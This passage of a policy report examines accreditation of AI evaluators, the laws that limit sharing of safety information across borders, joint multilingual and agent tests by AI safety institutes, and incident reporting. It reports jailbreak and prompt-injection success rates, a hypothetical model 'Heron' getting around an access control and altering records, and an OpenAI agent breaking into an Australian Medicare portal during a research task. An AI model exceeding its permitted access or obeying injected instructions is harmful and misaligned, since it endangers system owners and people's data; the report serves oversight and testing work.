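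Governments need such a clause because the arrangement does not bind them. According to Germany's accreditation body, mutual recognition follows only when a state refers to the arrangement in law, or when the parties to a voluntary scheme do so by contract (DAkkS, 2026). Some authorities do rely on it. The ITU, for instance, agreed to support and promote recognition of laboratories that Global ACI's signatories have accredited to test against ITU's technical recommendations (ITU, 2026). But in April 2026 DAkkS was attending Global ACI's meetings only as an observer. It was waiting for changes that European accreditation bodies had requested to the statutes, and Germany's economics ministry would have the final say on whether it joined.

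The accreditation chain provides some evidence on each part of trust. Accreditors check laboratories for competence, impartiality and reliability, according to Global ACI's *World Accreditation Day 2026* (2026). ISO/IEC 17025 also requires laboratories to keep clients' information confidential, and signatories commit to accepting each other's work. None of this measures how often a laboratory misses a problem, so laboratories also take proficiency tests. Peer evaluators may also be tempted to go easy on a body that will one day evaluate them.

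Accreditation works best where the test itself is settled. Two competent laboratories that measure lead in the same water should get nearly the same number, and chemists know how large the remaining error is. Medicines regulators also rely on one another's factory inspections, which require more judgement. AI evaluators have neither a settled test nor a known margin of error for most of the dangers that governments worry about.

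### What exists for AI evaluators in 2026

Kalkar and colleagues concluded in November 2026 that there are no criteria for accrediting or certifying AI evaluators, and no institutions to do it. Several accreditations have "AI" in the title, but most cover something other than how a model behaves.

Accreditation is most developed for management systems. BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, has accreditation from American, British and Dutch bodies to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Its auditors examine how a company manages AI, so a certified developer could still produce a model that gets around access controls. In Poland, NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) reports an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers security tests of internet-connected consumer devices. A French laboratory has the same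 accreditation for evaluations that include biometrics, a field with established testing standards, according to Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*.

ANAB (2026), an American accreditation body, has accredited a laboratory that inspects the safety of robots and other physical AI systems. NVIDIA runs the laboratory for companies that build with its Halos platform. A foreign regulator would want to know how NVIDIA separates the inspectors from the people who sell the platform.

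Singapore has come closest to accrediting people who test AI behaviour. In May 2026 its government announced the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* for firms that test generative AI applications, and expected it to open in the third quarter. The foundation checks each firm's methods, finances, staffing and track record, and accredits it for 12 months. It warns buyers that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't guarantee safety or cover later changes to the system. Firms must be committed to business activity in Singapore. The accreditation is the foundation's own, so a regulator in another country would still have to decide how much to rely on it. The programme also leaves out government institutes, whose results other governments would be most likely to use for frontier models.

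American states have started to regulate evaluators too, though their rules are not yet consistent. A Californian law of September 2026 lets an agency designate independent verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to use one. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028, but its law names no authority to decide which auditors qualify. A draft federal bill would have the American AI safety institute license evaluators. The institute also tests models, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that a body that licenses evaluators should not conduct evaluations itself.

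The shared methods accreditors would rely on are also incomplete. NAAIMES's July guidance covers automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of AI agents (systems that act on their own using tools) and of how likely a model is to misbehave, as well as how to interpret results. The Heron test, in which a model tries to get past an access control, falls largely outside the guidance. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The standard is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

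The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by assessors they choose. That is overstated, since government institutes also test models, but nobody accredits those institutes either. NAAIMES publishes methods but does not assess whether its members follow them.

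Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one. That may be true of a full accreditation system, which would need laws and money in every participating country. But the members of NAAIMES could start by sending one another models with planted faults, counting how many each institute finds, and having teams from other members inspect each institute's records and conflict-of-interest rules. This would give them a first estimate of m and some evidence of whether an institute treats its own country's companies the same as others.

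## Which laws stop safety information from crossing borders?

An institute willing to send its records to another government still needs legal permission. Sharing the records in the Heron case would involve four kinds of law. The hospital's logs name patients, so data protection law applies. The developer considers its training logs trade secrets. The testing institute's cyber tasks could fall under classification or export controls. Wherever the files end up, a journalist could request them under a freedom-of-information law.

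### Personal data

Test transcripts rarely contain personal data, because the institute's staff write the tasks and invent the people in them. Logs of real use are more likely to contain it. Heron's logs at the hospital would include patients' names, staff accounts and internet addresses, and developers' own safety records can hold similar material. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. If a foreign regulator needs three months to get legal permission to see the conversations, they may no longer exist.

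The European Union has some of the strictest transfer rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits sending personal data outside the EU without one of two protections, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) explains. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the destination country protects personal data well enough. The second is a set of safeguards between sender and recipient, usually the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The EU's own institutions, including the AI Office that enforces part of the AI Act, follow a separate regulation with very similar transfer rules.

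The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two European Commission arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States, Safe Harbour in 2015 (Schrems I) and Privacy Shield in 2020 (Schrems II). Both cases grew out of a complaint by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems about Facebook. Mondaq's *EU-US Data Transfers Under Threat* attributes the rulings mainly to American surveillance law and the lack of genuine redress, which left Europeans without protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU. The 2020 judgment allowed standard contractual clauses to continue, but data exporters must now check whether the destination country's law would stop the recipient from honouring them, because a contract between two companies does not bind an intelligence agency.

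The third arrangement, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that it was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participants. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, lost a challenge to it in the EU's General Court in September 2025, and his appeal to the Court of Justice is pending. In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The European Commission had relied partly on the FTC's independence when it approved the framework. *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (Hunton, 2026) reports that in July the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, asked the European Commission to examine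 whether the ruling affects the framework's validity. In August, Schrems said his lawyers were drafting another challenge. In November, a European Commission official told a conference that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not the US government's access to data.

The framework covers only companies, so its survival matters less for safety information than this litigation might suggest. A European hospital could use it to send Heron's logs to an American developer that takes part, and could use standard clauses instead if the court struck the framework down. But the American AI safety institute is a government centre and cannot join. A European regulator could send it logs that name patients only under a binding agreement between the two authorities, an administrative arrangement that a privacy regulator has approved (securities regulators have one), or the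 GDPR's exception for important reasons of public interest. European privacy regulators interpret the exception narrowly, so it might cover one urgent warning but probably not a routine exchange.

Usually the simplest solution is to remove the personal data. Regulators investigating Heron need to know the model version, its commands, the access control it got around and how many records it altered, none of which requires a patient's name. But removing names may not be enough. Hunton's *Advocate General Issues Opinion on Dynamic IP Addresses and GDPR Compensation Claims* (2026) summarises an opinion in which an adviser to the Court of Justice concluded that an internet address can be personal data for a recipient who has means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The opinion is not binding. Under its reasoning, a log with coded staff accounts could be anonymous to a regulator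 in a small buying country but personal data to an authority that can order the developer to match the codes with names. The sender would therefore have to consider each recipient's powers when deciding how much to remove.

In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, proposed a provision to clarify when people remain identifiable after a code replaces their names, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The provision would leave the GDPR's definition of personal data unchanged. Negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

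### Trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a developer's training logs leak from a foreign ministry, the developer cannot make them secret again. Developers therefore want a promise of confidentiality before they hand anything over, and that promise limits what the authority can tell its foreign partners. The institute that tested Heron had made such a promise.

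Article 78 of the EU's AI Act turns this promise into a legal duty. Authorities that apply the Act must respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and information that affects public or national security. The stated purpose, in European Commission's *Recital 167*, is to ensure "trustful and constructive cooperation" among the authorities. Paragraph 5 of the article contains a legal gateway, meaning a provision that permits an authority to pass confidential information to a foreign one. In the text that Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with a non-EU country's regulatory authorities if:

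- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with the relevant international and trade agreements;
- the two sides have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

On a strict reading, the words "regulatory authorities" would exclude the foreign bodies best able to use a technical file. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models but regulate nobody. The Commission could instead make the arrangement with a ministry or regulator that the testing body advises, but the ministry or regulator would then need permission to pass the file on.

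No confidentiality arrangement under paragraph 5 appears to be public as of November 2026. The closest is an administrative arrangement that the EU AI Office and Singapore's AI safety institute signed in November 2024. It covers information exchange, joint testing, shared tools and work on standards, according to EU Reporter, whose account mentions no guarantee of confidentiality. Without one, the two bodies can exchange methods and public results, but paragraph 5 would not let the AI Office send a developer's secrets. Britain is another obvious candidate for an arrangement. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk et al., March 2025) found that the AI Office and the British institute had overlapping mandates, and considered where the two should collaborate, coordinate, only communicate or stay separate. Timing may partly explain the lack of arrangements, since the Commission could not fine providers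 of general-purpose models before August 2026.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI but left Article 78 unchanged. The amendments strengthen the AI Office's powers over some AI systems that it supervises directly. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office can inspect a company's premises, copy its records and order it to give access to such a system. It may use the information it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". A foreign regulator investigating Heron under its own country's law would have a different purpose, so the AI Office might have to show that sharing the information would also serve its own enforcement. The office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including their main content and any penalties. Foreign governments can read those without a gateway, but only once the case is over.

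An analysis on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 in practice protects companies' trade secrets too much at the expense of oversight, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. The analysis concerns the EU's own regulators, but limits on their access also affect foreign regulators, because the AI Office cannot share information it never obtained.

The easiest way to share this information legally is often to get the developer's consent. Before testing Heron, the institute could have asked for permission to give the failure counts and the model version to governments whose hospitals were considering buying it. A developer that wants those sales has a reason to agree, and is more likely to do so before the test than after a bad result. Consent doesn't help when the developer has something to hide, which is when other governments most need the information.

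### Classification and export controls

A government classifies information when it judges that disclosure would harm national security. Only people with security clearance and a need to know may read it. Foreign officials generally receive it only under a security agreement between the two governments, and with the consent of the agency that produced it. American law is stricter about nuclear weapons, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment it exists. If a test gets an AI model to reveal accurate design details, it could therefore produce secrets that no official had decided to classify.

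Agencies often get around classification by writing two versions, a detailed one for cleared staff and a summary that partners may read, like the pared-down warning about the simulated hospital network. A foreign regulator could act on the summary but couldn't check it, so the regulator would have to judge the testing institute's miss rate from other evidence.

Export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, even if they are unclassified. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Published information generally falls outside these controls, so an institute that can safely publish a method can usually share it that way without a licence.

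The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday, 9 June (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a more limited group. The order arrived that Friday, and Anthropic disabled both models for every customer instead of trying to sort customers by nationality. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

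Most public information about the reasons for the directive comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in minimising the problem. The company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known software vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. National Law Review reported that a US official confirmed the directive, but the US government does not seem to have published its evidence.

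The order affected testers as well as customers. Before the launch, Anthropic had worked with the British institute, the American government and private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's description of the directive mentions no exception for allied governments, so the British testers would have lost access to the model just as someone claimed to have found a flaw in it. They could presumably keep their earlier results, since the directive as Anthropic described it restricted access to the models and not reports about them, but they could not use the models to check the American claim. Regulators elsewhere had to rely on a company's public statement unless Washington briefed them privately.

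A narrow exception would have reduced this damage. American export rules already let some goods and technology go to agencies of cooperating governments without an individual licence. A similar exception for allied AI safety institutes could let them keep testing a model while its sale abroad is suspended. It would not cover informal pressure, such as the White House's September request to withhold new models from the British institute, which was not an export order.

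### Disclosure law in the receiving country

Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to request records that a government holds, including records from abroad. An institute that sends a confidential report therefore has to rely on the recipient's officials, and possibly its courts, to keep the report secret. The protection for foreign documents varies considerably:

| Receiving government | What the law provides for a confidential foreign document |
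|---|---|
| Canada | Officials must refuse to release it unless the foreign government consents or has already published it |
| European Union institutions | They must refuse if release would undermine international relations |
| United Kingdom | Officials may refuse only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release |
| United States | There is no general exemption for foreign documents; agencies rely on others, such as those for classified or confidential commercial information |

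The British test gives a sender the least certainty of the first three, because an information commissioner or a tribunal may later weigh the public interest differently from the officials who promised confidentiality. Other British exemptions, including one for information given in confidence, may also apply. A report sent to all ten members of NAAIMES is subject to each member's disclosure rules, and the most permissive rules determine whether it stays secret. The EU would also have to consider a partner's disclosure law before finding a confidentiality arrangement adequate under Article 78.

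How much public records laws deter institutes from sharing reports is hard to measure, because a report that nobody sends leaves no public record. Senders can reduce the risk of release by marking a document as confidential and getting the recipient to promise to consult them about any request for it. They can also let foreign officials read a file on the sender's server without keeping a copy, although any notes the officials take are records of their own government. In the United States, classifying a foreign report would protect it from release, but staff without clearance could not read it, and they might include many of the engineers who could repeat a test.

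### Would freer data flows help?

Governments have tried for several years to make data transfers easier. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, proposed "data free flow with trust" at Davos in January 2019, and the G20 leaders took up the idea in Osaka that June. Their declaration named privacy, intellectual property and security as challenges to address, so on paper the idea covers more than personal data. But it is a political principle and does not authorize officials to send confidential files.

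The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system grew out of an APEC scheme, and its founding members in 2022 included the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. An approved certifier checks a company's privacy practices against common requirements, and the company can then use the certificate to receive personal data from countries that accept it. The EU does not accept the certificate as a basis for transfers under the GDPR. Since the system certifies companies, it would not help a safety institute that wanted to receive hospital logs from another government.

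The OECD's declaration on government access to personal data, which its members and the EU adopted in December 2022, addresses concerns the EU's Court of Justice raised in the Schrems cases. It sets out shared principles for how national security and law enforcement agencies obtain personal data from companies, including a legal basis, prior approval, independent oversight and redress. If governments follow these principles, courts and privacy regulators may be more willing to allow transfers. However, the declaration is not binding, and the Court judges a country's actual law and practice.

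Even if all three initiatives worked perfectly, they would clear only the hospital's log for sharing across borders, and most of that could be shared anyway with the names removed. Confidentiality promises and security rules would still block the institute's 200 transcripts and the developer's training log. Easier transfers of personal data would matter more when identity is part of the evidence, for instance if one person used several models in different countries to plan an attack. National data rules in Southeast Asia and Africa can add further restrictions, but removing names helps there too.

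The privacy initiatives may be more useful as models for rules on company secrets. A declaration like the OECD's could commit governments to use a developer's files only for safety, keep them away from officials who support competing firms, and give the developer a remedy after a leak. Independent inspectors could check a receiving institute's security, as CBPR certifiers check a company's privacy practices. Such an arrangement could also provide the guarantee that Article 78 requires, if it covered institutes as well as regulators.

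## What have AI safety institutes shared so far?

Members of NAAIMES have avoided most of these legal obstacles by testing publicly available models on tasks that contain no secrets. They have exchanged test methods, software, translated tasks and scores but, as far as is publicly known, no unreleased models. Even in these easy conditions, institutes sometimes reached different verdicts on the same behaviour, so accepting another country's passing result can also mean accepting its judgement of what counts as safe.

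### How the network developed

At the Seoul AI summit on 21 May 2024, governments issued a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science. The network of AI safety institutes builds on that statement, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Ten members formed it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

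In San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped that name, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed commitment to the science of measuring AI. The coordinator helps shape the network's work but has no stated authority over the other members.

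In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, publish enough for others to repeat it, match the test conditions to its purpose, check the results for faults, report each test separately, explain the main findings to non-specialists, state the uncertainty, and allow for differences in language and culture. The members also left five questions open:

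- whether a test should rest on a theory of how a capability leads to harm;
- what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short;
- what information they should share;
- how flexible report templates should be;
- how to test a complete AI system, as opposed to the model inside it.

Individual members addressed some of these questions in July. The Canadian institute argued for openness, and the Singaporean institute wrote about testing whole systems. The AI Security Institute reports that the French institute advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which results would change someone's decision.

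The network also finished its first guidance that month, *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Institutes that follow it should get more comparable scores. They reserve about 20–30% of the questions for the reported results and score every model's answers by the same criteria, but can prompt each model differently to measure its best performance. They also record which company's servers ran the model, since this can affect how it performs.

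None of these documents requires a member to run a test, share a result or accept another member's findings. The joint tests are better evidence of how far the members can work together.

### Testing two models in ten languages

In the months before February 2025, the network's members carried out their second joint exercise, which examined whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine members, all except the United States, and names Singapore as the leader. Japan's chapter describes Japan as leading in collaboration with Singapore, while *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists Britain as a leader too.

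The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. They translated these, in full or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using its own testing platform, Moonshot. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at each institute also judged the responses in their own languages, and their judgments overrode the model's.

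On average, the human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. The published results do not show which model is which. The average score for safeguards in every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English, but in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

Japan also ran the Japanese prompts itself. Prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's original ones, succeeded against one model in 63.7% of Japanese attempts and 26.3% of English ones. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. Japanese regulators relying only on English tests would have seriously underestimated the risk from the first model.

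The judge model was a poor substitute for people, disagreeing with them on 18.9% of Japanese responses, 15.0% of Telugu responses and 10.6% of Mandarin responses. Japan's chapter breaks down 400 responses from each of the two models. People rejected 81 of the first model's responses and 30 of the second's, and the judge missed 40 (49%) and 19 (63%) of these, respectively. It never rejected a response that people accepted. These miss rates are for single responses, so they do not fit directly into the rule for accepting a foreign pass, which concerns whole models. But an institute that sent its partners only the automatic scores would have made both models look safer than they were.

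The true gap may be wider. The Japanese team pointed out that annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, so some may have deferred to the judge on borderline cases.

### Where people disagreed

Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages arose because the model answered differently. Many of the rest reflected differences in annotators' judgement. One prompt asked how a rogue agent might learn to disable copyright enforcement. The English and French responses were similar, but the French annotator thought the detail was enough to act on and the English annotator did not. In another case, a model accidentally repeated a secret password. The annotator of the Chinese responses counted the attack as successful, but the annotator of the English ones did not.

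Some differences in judgment came from national law. One prompt, intended to test copyright violations, concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016, so it did not consider the request harmful. Governments that agree on how to run a test may still need separate answer keys for questions like this.

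Translation also changed the test. When an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting was translated into Malay, it became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. Vij and colleagues conclude that institutes should adapt prompts to each language and culture, not just translate them. However, the adapted prompts are harder to compare.

### Testing agents

The network published its third exercise, on AI agents, at its Vancouver meeting in July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cybersecurity. The same nine members took part.

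In Singapore's strand, two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight, attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages using simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests in which a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money, or in which a careless agent might send a password to the wrong person. An agent had to refuse the malicious tasks and handle the ordinary ones without doing harm. Refusing an ordinary request counted as a failure.

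The closed model passed 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages), and the open-weight model passed 23% (14% to 35%). Of two judge models, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worse than the judge in the earlier exercise, although the tasks and models were different. This time the organisers kept the judges' verdicts apart from the main annotation sheet.

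A pass did not always mean that an agent was careful. The Canadian annotators found that the open-weight model withstood hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. They suspected it couldn't follow the Farsi instructions, because its tools also failed more often in Farsi. They expect agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves. A government that accepted such a pass would need to know why the model had passed, and to test again when the developer released a better version.

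Annotators also disagreed about what a safe action is, for example whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Some tended to force a pass or fail verdict, while others more readily marked a task as impossible to assess. The report's Farsi chapter gives the closed model's English pass rate as 57.1% and its French chapter gives it as 60%, possibly because the teams treated the unassessable tasks differently.

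Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the cyber strand of the third joint testing exercise, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. The three institutes running the strand gave two openly released models the same settings and ten attempts at each of 119 hacking puzzles. Each institute then varied something, such as the number of tokens (units of text) a model could use or the temperature, which controls how random its answers are.

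The choice of puzzles mattered far more than any of these settings. In one comparison, the two models solved 67.5% and 56.5% of the puzzles in the Intercode collection, but only 10.5% and 8.2% of those in Cybench, which is harder. A minister can therefore learn little from a model's success rate on hacking puzzles without knowing which puzzles were used.

Faults in the test environment also distorted the scores. A keyword search found signs of trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. One task told the models to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Someone who saw only the scores would have blamed the model for these failures.

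The report also contains a mistake in the list of key findings at the end, which swaps the results for two models. In the full analysis, raising the temperature lowered model E's success rate and barely affected model F's. An institute that received only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

### Two institutes, two sets of software

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran a bilateral test of whether AI agents leak data during routine work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how three agents were given 12 jobs, such as welcoming a new employee or processing a refund, with nobody attacking the system. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main features of the test, but each built its own software and simulated environment. None of the agents completed every job both correctly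 and safely.

The scoring dealt with two problems from the network's exercise. Each job had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, worded as facts where possible. For instance, the judge would check whether an email contained an access key, not whether the agent had leaked anything sensitive. If an agent never got as far as sending the email, the criterion did not count towards its safety score, but the institutes recorded how often this happened. This made it harder for an incompetent agent to pass for a safe one, as may have happened in Farsi.

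Building two environments is more work, but it guards against mistakes that the institutes could share by using a common method. If both environments show an agent disclosing the same information, a fault in one institute's software is an unlikely explanation. If the results differ, the institutes have to work out whether the agent, the tools or the judge caused the difference. The network makes this easier by holding the software constant.

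### What the members exchanged, and who gets access

The institutes gave one another prompts, translations, simulated tools, annotation guides, scores and records of what the agents did. Britain contributed code and a statistical framework for comparing test settings. The United States took part in neither exercise, but it had published the version of Cybench that the cyber strand used, and its institute has written a paper with the British one on analysing test logs. Thurnherr's scheme would let institutes share most of this material by default or case by case.

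The published exercises did not involve unreleased models, developers' confidential files or results tied to a named model. Members may share more in private, which public records would not show.

Not every member of a joint test had control over it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's role in the multilingual exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenya annotated the Kiswahili responses and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or define the measures, and the paper found no record that it had direct access to the models. The criticism is fair, but it would also apply to some richer members. France and Canada also annotated results from Singapore's platform, and only Japan and Australia ran independent tests. The models and prompts were available to download, so Kenya could have repeated the test if it had the computing power. Kenya had a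 larger role in the agent exercise, where it wrote ten of the fraud tasks and the tools for them.

The greater inequality is in access to unreleased models. The United States and Britain have arrangements to test some models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*, but most other members do not. Singapore's experience suggests that technical skill is not enough to get this access. Its institute led the network's work on languages and built the platform the other members used, yet its October 2026 agreement with Anthropic gives it no priority access to unreleased models.

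The agreement covers technical exchanges on evaluating models, testing standards and responding to incidents. Organisations in Singapore can also apply to a verification programme that lets them use Anthropic's latest released models to test their own cybersecurity. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and is working to extend it to selected Singaporean government agencies. These programmes help people defend their networks after a model is released. If Singapore were the buying country in the Heron example, its institute could not test Heron until hospitals could buy it. Before then, it would have to rely on whatever the British or American government was willing and permitted to share.

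### Why the name changed

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has dropped "safety" from its name, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The change can be read as a retreat from safety. The British and American institutes had already removed the word from their own names in 2025. The British announcement of the network's new name links public trust in AI to adoption, jobs and business growth, and hardly mentions preventing harm. The gaps in the July guidance on safeguards and misbehaviour also support this reading.

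On the more favourable reading, governments can agree on measurement as a technical base while they disagree about regulation. The members were already working this way before the network was renamed. Both reports on the joint exercises state that test results were not the main focus, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says the agent exercise aimed to improve methods, not to rank models. Safety work has also continued since the renaming. Singapore and South Korea published their test of data leaks six months later, and the network plans to cover agents in its next guidance.

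NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits the American centre with founding the network. It openly states that the centre's participation is meant to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the centre will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST adds that the February consensus reflects many of the centre's efforts, including its draft guide to automated testing, on which the network's July guidance builds.

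This statement supports parts of both readings. A government that describes its aims in these terms might well have left a network that wanted common safety limits, but it hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied much of the technical groundwork. Keeping it in the network probably meant narrowing the agenda, which leaves each government to decide for itself what score is good enough.

American influence over the methods is a smaller problem for the other members than American control over access to unreleased models. The draft guide is public, so any institute can look for choices that favour American developers and propose changes. But members that cannot test a model before its release have no comparable way to check an American finding about it.

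## How do governments warn one another about AI incidents?

Australia helped found NAAIMES, but it heard nothing through the network when an AI agent from the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, in an e-mail to a mailbox for public tip-offs.

### The Medicare breach

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was given the task of researching public medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures on Australia's public health insurance. There it got the server to run commands sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI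 said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) suggests this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds some later steps.

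| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 55 |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the e-mail | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and reports it to the national cyber security centre | 89 |
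| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI safety institute have heard | 93 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach in New York | 97 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. It found the breach only because it reviewed old records after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told The Straits Times that the review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to examine. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Albanese said the investigation would look at why.

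OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Australia. Lehane admitted that the company should have been much faster. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee.

The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Services Australia's security team works around the clock, but staff checked the tip-off mailbox only once a day. OpenAI had presented its message as a report of a "security vulnerability", so staff first checked whether the flaw was real, although the message also described what the agent had done with it. Australia's AI safety institute, which would be the natural contact for its foreign counterparts, was among the last to hear.

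The process worked well in one respect, because Services Australia could confirm the flaw by testing its own server instead of taking OpenAI's word for it. A government that receives a foreign test result usually cannot check it so easily. Incident warnings therefore require less trust in the sender's competence than passed safety tests do, if they contain enough detail for the recipient to find the problem.

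### Reporting duties in Europe and the United States

A company's warning can reach foreign governments indirectly, if the law makes the company report to an authority that may pass the report on. The main duties compare as follows:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | May it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential details only under an Article 78 arrangement |
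| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system, such as some medical or hiring software | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened | As for Article 55 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain kinds of deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The law names state bodies and the federal government as further recipients, but no foreign ones |
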